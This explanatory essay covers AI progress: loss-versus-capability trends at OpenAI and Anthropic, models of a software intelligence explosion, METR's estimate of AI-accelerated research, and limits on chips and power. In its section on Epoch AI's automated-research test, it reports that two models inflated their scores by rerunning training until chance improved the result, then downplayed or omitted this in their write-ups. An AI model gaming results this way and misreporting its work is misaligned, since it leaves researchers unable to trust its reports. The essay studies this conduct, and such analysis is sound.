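### Capabilities rose while loss stood still

Anthropic has scored some of OpenAI's models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives those scores alongside OpenAI's losses.

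| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on the company's own test text, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

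These gains came later in training, mainly from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The gains may be less general than they appear from the scores. Epoch AI cautions that the measures on which it found an acceleration in this period are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

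So for about two years, larger pretraining runs were not the main source of OpenAI's progress. They may still have made that progress possible, because reinforcement learning seems to work better on a stronger base model.

### Loss then fell faster than capabilities rose

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a change in trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In Anthropic's scores, OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, then 27 points in the 19 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

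METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note on December 5. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use additional output tokens. For example, a model that can't multiply two large numbers in one step may succeed if it writes out the intermediate results. Capability tests let models write at length, while pretraining loss measures each prediction without any reasoning beforehand.

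On this account, OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 became much better at using long answers while their base model stayed nearly the same. In 2026 the base models improved quickly. Overall performance could then have kept rising at a similar rate if the gains from longer answers had slowed.

OpenAI also found that as loss fell, its models could complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which fits this explanation. A direct test would be to score the whole series with reasoning turned off. If Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich are right, those scores should start rising faster in early 2026. Their note is a hypothesis for now, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

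The indices might also respond late, if developers need time to adapt reinforcement learning to a new base model. Or lower loss on code may bring smaller gains elsewhere. Lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers even on the same questions, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. For example, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 51% would always be right, with a loss of 0.67. A second model might give the right answer 99% on nine questions in ten, but on the tenth give 30% to the right answer and 70% to a wrong one. It would be wrong a tenth of the time, yet its loss would be 0.13.

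### Anthropic's record

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded to OpenAI on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different text, so only the trends are comparable.

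| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

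Anthropic's loss fell by about 6% a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 it fell at an annual rate of about 12%, or 17% if the comparison runs to the unreleased November model. The equivalent rates for OpenAI are roughly 2% before the break and nearly 20% after it. METR also thinks Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

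The ratio of capability gain to loss reduction also varies in Anthropic's record. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the score rose by 4.7 points and the loss fell by 0.002. In the next version, the score rose by 4.8 points, but the loss fell by more than five times as much.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far less. By comparison, xAI used about 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. This is strong evidence that better methods and data can make up for a smaller final training run.

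McCandlish gave only an upper limit, with no figures for individual models, so this is weaker evidence about growth over time. Anthropic could have increased its training compute from 1e25 to 9e25 FLOP without reaching the limit.

Kaplan believes that recent gains in capability have come mostly from algorithmic progress. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 1e26 FLOP in a single training run. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it. If he is right, progress no longer needs ever-larger final training runs but may still need a growing supply of chips.

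### Possible causes of the faster fall

More pretraining compute is the simplest explanation for OpenAI's break. The company's gigawatt-scale data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, was due for completion in 2026, and OpenAI could have increased its pretraining compute several-fold at once after reusing one base model for more than a year. Under the Chinchilla exponent, with an irreducible loss of 0.5, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.761 takes about 16 times as much effective compute. That is a large increase, but possible for a company that had kept its base models small.

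GPT-4.5 is evidence that size alone doesn't explain the improvement. It was OpenAI's big pretraining effort of early 2025, yet its loss was only about a fifth of the way from GPT-4o's to GPT-6.2 Astra's. The later GPT-5.5 had a loss similar to GPT-4.5's, so most of the improvement came after GPT-5.5. Either the newest runs were larger still or OpenAI had found better methods.

Better algorithms and data probably explain some of the fall, since Anthropic lowered its loss with fairly modest training runs. Some of this work may be quite ordinary. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of working out how much code to include in the training text. That choice could especially affect OpenAI's figures, because the company measures loss on code. A model trained on more code could improve on this test without improving as much at other things.

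AI systems could have helped speed up the search for better methods. METR thinks such help probably caused most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's capabilities, but the break in loss is much sharper at OpenAI. Without a similar assessment of OpenAI, it is hard to tell whether AI helped more there or something else caused the difference. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he does not think it has already happened.

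One suggestion on the forum LessWrong is that OpenAI released several years of delayed improvements close together. On this view, the company had trouble with a new pretraining method in 2025, fixed it for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and then used what it had learned in a larger model. The dates fit reasonably well. The news site The Information reported in December 2025 on a new OpenAI model code-named Garlic, and Mowshowitz sees pretraining begin to improve again with GPT-5.3. If this is right, part of the steep fall is OpenAI catching up, and the pace should drop once it has used its backlog. It would also help explain why the break is milder for Anthropic, whose loss had kept falling.

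### Whether the break is real

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little test data. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample, so chance differences between samples cannot explain the break, but an unrepresentative sample could still distort the trend. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from 546 kinds of English text and code to avoid assuming that results on one kind carry over to the others.

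The age of the code could matter too. If much of the sample dates from 2025 or 2026, it may use tools and conventions that appeared after OpenAI trained its older models. Newer models would have seen them in training and would predict the code better for that reason alone. This could produce a sudden improvement even if OpenAI had steadily improved its methods and increased its compute.

A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may also have distorted the earlier, flat part of the curve. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 3% longer on average, an equally good model would have a loss about 3% higher. At a loss of 0.90 that is 0.027, more than enough to hide a modest improvement in 2024. It would not explain the fall in 2026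 unless OpenAI had changed its tokens again.

Dates can also distort the slope. OpenAI's chart places released models at their release dates, although pretraining ends earlier. If the company shortened the wait between pretraining and release in 2026, its loss would appear to fall faster than its research was improving. The wait can be significant. In August, Anthropic had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's a month later.

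The acceleration is probably not entirely an artefact, since Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 on different text. But Anthropic's acceleration was milder, so it gives little support to the exact factor of seven.

### The compute data that would decide between the explanations

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute in place of dates. The explanations predict different patterns on such a chart.

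| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| More pretraining compute | Old and new models lie close to one curve |
| Better algorithms or data | The 2026 models have a lower loss than the old curve gives for the same compute |
| Delayed fixes | Some models from 2024 and 2025 have an unusually high loss for their compute, and the later ones return to the earlier trend |
| Help from AI | The improvement at equal compute keeps speeding up as AI does more of the research |
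| Measurement artefact | The break disappears on other kinds of text, or when OpenAI measures loss per character |

To draw this chart, OpenAI would have to publish each base model's pretraining compute separately from the compute used for reinforcement learning. It would also need to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Otherwise a run could look efficient only because some of its compute was left out.

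Even then, it would be difficult to tell whether an algorithmic improvement at equal compute came from AI systems, more staff or more experiments. Quarterly figures for experimental compute and research staff would help narrow down the cause. If experimental compute had grown several-fold just before the break, the extra experiments might explain the improvement without any help from AI. If experimental compute and staff had both grown at their usual rates, AI assistance would be a more likely cause, though a backlog of older discoveries could produce the same result for a while.

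OpenAI could also retrain small models of several sizes with its 2023 and 2026 recipes, using equal compute for both recipes at each size, and test them on the same code. This would directly measure how much the methods and data had improved and show whether the advantage grew with scale. If it did, OpenAI would need larger runs to get the full benefit of its better methods.

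## Whether AI systems could keep progress going on a fixed stock of chips

So far, human researchers have found better methods while their supply of chips kept growing. If AI systems did the research instead, a developer might keep improving its software without buying more chips. Each improvement would let the existing chips run more or better AI researchers, which would find the next improvement sooner. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker exclude this loop from their slowdown forecast by assumption. If the loop is strong enough, progress could accelerate on fixed hardware, and the claim that nothing can replace growth in physical compute would be false.

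### How the loop would work

Training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the chips needed to train a frontier model at that time could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Forethought expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

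The first AI systems able to do all of AI research might need a lot of computation to run. If each copy took thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, so the same chips would do the work of more experts.

Diminishing returns work against this growth, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

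If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the second lasts a month and a half and the third about five weeks. Improvements still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Progress speeds up whenever each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

### The threshold at r = 1

A single ratio, r, summarises this contest:

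r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Both growth rates are logarithmic. When both are steady, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. Twice as many AI researchers share the work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of:

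2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the factor is 1 and efficiency grows exponentially. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if r is above 1, each takes less time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Days for each of the first five doublings | Total days for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 152 |
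| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 | 122 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 74 |

Even with an r of 0.7, efficiency grows 32-fold in ten months. Forethought compares this very roughly with the current pace of frontier AI, which also benefits from more and better chips. So if AI could already do all the research when the supply of chips was frozen, progress might stay fast for a year or so before the slowdown became obvious.

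With r above 1, efficiency in the equations becomes infinite in a finite time, about nine months if r stays at 1.2. In practice, r would have to fall as software approached the best that the hardware allows. Forethought sees no good reason to expect that limit to lie just above human ability, so software could improve a great deal before reaching it.

### Estimates of r

We can estimate r from past human research by dividing a field's growth in efficiency by the growth in its research effort. Forethought collected estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI.

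| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding out whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States. Forethought advises being especially skeptical of this figure.

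These estimates leave out new abilities and gains from prompting, tools and fine-tuning. Forethought allowed for those and guessed that r was between 1 and 4. It then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, because the supply of chips had been growing throughout and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. The threshold of 1 is the midpoint of the lowered range on a logarithmic scale.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. A comparison by Tadepalli lists their central estimate of r as 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models as 1.89.

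Tadepalli's own estimate of r depends heavily on measuring efficiency correctly. He takes efficiency to grow about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which are rates of 0.92 and 0.86 on a logarithmic scale. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07. With the same staff growth, Epoch AI's best guess of a 10x annual gain in training efficiency would give about 2.7, and the 1.6x gain that Gundlach reported for the NanoGPT speedrun would give about 0.55. The published estimates of algorithmic progress therefore allow for anything from a quick fade to a sharp acceleration.

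### Methods that work better at scale

Estimates of r may also be too high because some methods become more valuable as training runs grow. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson (2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*) supposes that mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones in a run of 1e20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 1e25 FLOP.

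If researchers discover the method when runs are small but calculate its benefit after compute has grown, they will credit algorithms with the full factor of 4, even though the method would have been worth only 1.1x without the extra compute. On the logarithmic scale used for r, that overstates the gain more than 14-fold. During a software intelligence explosion there would be hardly any extra compute, so an r calculated this way would be far too high.

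Davidson accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small. He guesses that AI companies compare each new model with a fairly recent one, which leaves little time for compute to grow. Suppose a company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the measured gain is 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, the company could use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with 1e25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5e25 FLOP to match that model, the gain on fixed compute is 2.5x.

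This correction is much smaller than the one from 4x to 1.1x, but it could still push r below the threshold if r is already close to it. Going from 3.3x to 2.5x lowers the logarithmic growth rate by about a quarter, which would turn an r of 1.2 into roughly 0.9. Davidson's reply is also weaker for estimates that compare methods many years apart. He wants companies to publish real figures to replace his invented ones.

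### More researchers with the same number of chips

A larger difficulty is that AI researchers need chips for their experiments. A million researchers might have many good ideas but too few chips to test them. If the supply of chips for experiments limits progress, adding researchers will achieve little.

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, a company that wants to minimise its costs will raise its ratio of labour to compute by σ%. When σ is above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and when it is below 1 they are complements. If labour and compute have equal weights, a standard formula for research output is:

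output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and compute. The table shows how research output changes as labour grows while compute stays fixed.

| Increase in labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.82x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 100x | 1.98x | 10x | 30x |
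| 1,000x | 1.998x | 32x | 266x |

If the elasticity of substitution between AI researchers and compute is 0.5, adding researchers on a fixed stock of chips can at most double research output, however many are added. If the elasticity is 2, a thousand times as many researchers produce 266 times as much research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that the two were substitutes in their baseline model but complements in a second version that accounts for the size of the best AI models of the time.

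The results can differ so much because it isn't obvious how to count compute. If a company gets ten times as many chips and its best model also takes ten times as much compute to train, the company can carry out ten times as many operations but no more full-scale tests than before. How scarce compute looks therefore depends on whether small experiments are informative or researchers must test their ideas near the size of the best models.

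Forethought gives several reasons to expect that small experiments would be enough to keep progress going. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted some of its properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI systems doing the research could catch mistakes before an experiment began, choose more informative tests and stop each run as soon as the result was clear. They could concentrate on prompting, tools and fine-tuning, which take less compute. As algorithms improve, experiments of a given quality take less compute, so the same chips can run more of them.

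But OpenAI was predicting the performance of a method it had already chosen. Finding a better method is harder, because results from small runs can be misleading, as Paino found with GPT-4.5. If the decisive experiments need a large share of a company's chips, more efficient algorithms will not let the company run more of them.

Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 for r counts only staff as a research input. If experimental compute matters as much as staff and has been growing fourfold a year, the combined input has been growing about 3.1-fold a year, and r falls to 0.82. If chips are fixed and experiments don't come to need less compute, only the labour half of the input can grow, which halves the strength of the loop to 0.41. If better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs as fast as they increase the number of AI researchers, the strength returns to 0.82.

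AI systems that do research also run on chips, so with a fixed stock, running more of them leaves less compute for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental, inference and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and data.

Historical data may never settle this question, because no leading developer has had to work with a fixed supply of chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for testing it directly. For example, a company could give similar research teams different numbers of chips and compare their progress. If the teams with few chips did nearly as well, labour could probably replace a good deal of compute.

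### How long each round takes

A better algorithm contributes little to the loop until it has been used to train a better model, and training a frontier model takes months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the time per generation quickly shrinks towards zero. If every generation took three months, there would be only four in a year, so growth would stay finite, though it could still be faster than exponential if each generation improved by a larger factor than the last.

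Forethought expects training times to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If efficiency improved 30-fold, a developer could use a factor of three to cut a two-month training run to about three weeks, and the remaining factor of ten to build a better model. A developer might also improve its models by fine-tuning them or giving them better tools, without training new ones from scratch. Still, efficiency can double every five days, as in the last row of the table for r, only if the whole loop becomes that fast.

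### When people still do part of the research

Forethought's model begins when AI can do all of the research. Tadepalli instead assumes that some tasks always remain for people, though their share keeps shrinking. He objects to treating many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong researcher. That would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

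In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to take over more research tasks and to do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it has taken over, both at a fast enough rate. If only the work per unit of compute improves, progress is eventually limited by how fast people can do the remaining tasks. A fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work if AI takes over tasks without this improvement.

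He measures each kind of improvement relative to the growth of research inputs, and both ratios must exceed 1. The ratio for work per unit of compute is the 1.07 given above. He estimates how quickly AI takes over tasks from the growth of METR's time horizon, counting only the part he attributes to better software. In METR's task set, each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting ratio is 3.45, so the number of AI researchers that fixed chips can run is the more likely limit.

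Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the plausible ranges, and 49% of them led to an explosion. He cautions against reading the 49% as a probability. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The model is optimistic in some respects. It assumes that AI can do any research task below a certain length, though METR found recent models much weaker at tasks that call for judgement. It also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu investigated, so the 49% figure applies only if there is no such bottleneck.

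### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. But he estimates from current data that this loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement leads to further improvements worth at least as much. At the strength Naam estimates, an initial improvement would lead to further improvements worth only 10% to 20% as much, then 1% to 4%, and so on, adding a total of 11% to 25% to the original gain.

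In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, and that impressive benchmark gains bring sharply diminishing returns in practice. Keeping up the current pace has taken exponentially more resources, and as ideas get harder to find, developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains.

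Naam's estimate is hard to compare with Tadepalli's ratios because it comes from current data, while the ratios describe where progress is heading as AI takes over more of the research. The loop could become stronger as people do less of the work. Naam recognises that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. One of his arguments, that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, became harder to defend within six weeks.

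### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked on it at the company for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models.

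The team's main public evidence was METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval is 1.5x to 2.8x, and other reasonable analyses of the scores gave speed-ups from 1.1x to 2.9x.

Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4x. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the results from public models alone. He no longer finds that explanation credible when the newest internal models are included.

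Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

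Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up its competitors. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the assessment that bears most directly on whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop. Even METR, which had full access to the redacted evidence, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

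Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

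### What a doubled pace implies about labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the overall pace of progress to infer how much AI has sped up researchers. If AI has doubled that pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows through better algorithms and larger training runs. If each had contributed half of the growth and only algorithmic progress sped up, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, because (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause.

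Better algorithms in turn depend on labour and experiments. If these matter equally and σ is 1, doubling research output with the same experiments takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the figure to roughly 10 times, because several months of faster research will already have made some of the easier discoveries. Anthropic staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times from internal models.

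Direct measurements are still scarce. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that randomly assigned participants to work with Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The pilot compared two AI models on one task, so it can't confirm a 10x speed-up over working without AI, but it suggests that newer models save researchers substantial time.

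If AI labour made algorithmic progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast, as in Cotra's calculation, labour and compute must be less complementary than in the σ = 0.5 example, where research output could at most double. But if it took ten times the labour to double the overall pace, labour is still a poor replacement for the other inputs. Cotra also notes that without faster growth in compute, AI would have to speed researchers up more and more just to hold progress at its new rate.

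Anthropic's supply of chips was growing during this period. The assessment is good evidence that AI can speed up research in a company with more compute every year, but nobody has yet observed the loop on a fixed stock of chips.

### Epoch AI's test of automated research

Forethought's version of the loop needs AI that can do research without human help. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of this ability, which Owen and Bye (2026) summarise in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Models had to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published. SDPO lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes.

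Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, whose training data did not include the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They had to propose ideas, write code, run experiments and improve on a strong existing method.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, while Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower and appeared to copy earlier techniques. Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. Sol left them out of its own. A human researcher would have to check such work carefully, which reduces the time it saves.

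The models had difficulty implementing a known idea as well as finding a new one. GPT-6 Astra, which had apparently memorised details of SDPO, got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

The test covers one method, with a budget that is small for a leading company, so it doesn't contradict METR's findings. AI can save researchers a lot of time on coding and experiments while people still choose the ideas and check the results. But the calculations in which r alone decides the outcome apply only once AI can do the choosing and checking too. Owen and Bye think AI is far from automating its own research, though they add that recent models do far better on the test than models would have done a year earlier.

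## Whether money, power and chips can sustain the growth

Unless AI systems learn to do research without more chips, the pace of progress will depend on how long companies can keep adding them. Forecasters have predicted before that adding chips would soon become unaffordable.

### The slowdown that CSET predicted in 2022

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used to train the largest AI models was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5x a year. CSET calculated in *AI and Compute* (2022) that if this growth continued at constant prices, training a single model would cost more than the annual output of the United States by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that would happen only 11 months later. Chips would run out sooner than money, because by December 2025 training one model would require every processor in every data centre for three years.

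CSET concluded that a slowdown was coming and might already have begun. Training was expensive, chips were scarce, and very large models caused congestion as thousands of processors passed results to one another.

The 3.4-month doubling did end. Had it continued from GPT-3, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used about 6e28 FLOP, more than 100 times as much as Grok 4. But a trend that can't continue at one rate may continue at a lower one for years. CSET expected growth to slow rather than stop abruptly, and the slower growth that followed, about 5x a year, has lasted far longer than CSET's tone suggested. CSET also estimated that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 3.9e25 FLOP and cost about $200 million. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which took about half that much compute to train.

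### Chips, spending and electricity in 2026

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, but that growth may have slowed further. Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant and thinks it may be a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers are growing too. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada paper, estimates that raw compute capacity in the United States more than tripled in both 2024 and 2025.

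Finished AI chips require high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, as well as the processors themselves. Memory and packaging were the bottlenecks in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Spending has also risen steeply. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected a 75% increase in 2026, to at least $700 billion, in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Bank of America forecast in October that data centre spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028*. That is growth of about 45% a year. If chips also delivered 30% more compute per dollar each year, the amount of compute companies buy would grow about 1.9x a year, slower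 than the recent 2.5x.

Projections of electricity use also suggest a slowdown. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In November 2026 the agency projected that they would use about 1,000 TWh in 2030 (reported in Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales 2026) adds that the projection involves $4 trillion of spending, and that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running at full power all year, those sites would use 438 TWh, or 85% of the projected increase.

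If AI received the entire increase in electricity that the IEA projects, the world's AI compute could grow about 1.8x a year until 2030. This rough estimate assumes that compute per watt keeps improving by about a third each year, as OpenAI's figures imply it had been. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. At the same ratio, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then operating worldwide would use about 157 TWh a year, which is the starting point for the estimate.

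Growth of 2.5x a year would require more than 3,500 TWh of electricity by 2030, several times what the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects all data centres to use. So the recent growth in chips and the IEA's projection can't both hold until 2030 unless chip efficiency improves much faster. The IEA sees possible upside in the longer term, once near-term bottlenecks ease.

### The case for 1e29 FLOP by 2030

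Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that training compute can keep growing 4x to 5x a year until 2030. The largest training run would then use about 1e29 FLOP, or 200 times as much as Grok 4. It would need roughly 10 gigawatts of power, more than all but the largest power plants generate, and a cluster of chips costing about $200 billion. The cluster would have many uses over its life, so one model's share of the cost would be in the billions.

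Epoch AI considers each requirement difficult but achievable. AI developers' revenues had been tripling every year and would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if that continued. Existing spending plans were consistent with the trend until 2028. A developer could spread one training run across several data centres, so that no single site had to supply 10 gigawatts. It could also add power quickly with solar panels and batteries, or with gas generators that don't need a grid connection.

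Chip supply also leaves some room for larger runs. In 2025 the largest runs used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while they were running. If total capacity grew 2.3x a year, as Epoch AI expected, a run of 1e29 FLOP in mid-2030 would need about 8% of it. If capacity grew 1.8x a year, which the IEA's electricity projection seems to allow, the same run would need about a quarter. Epoch AI's earlier study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gave a more optimistic estimate, that manufacturers could supply enough chips for a run of between 1e29 and 5e30 FLOP.

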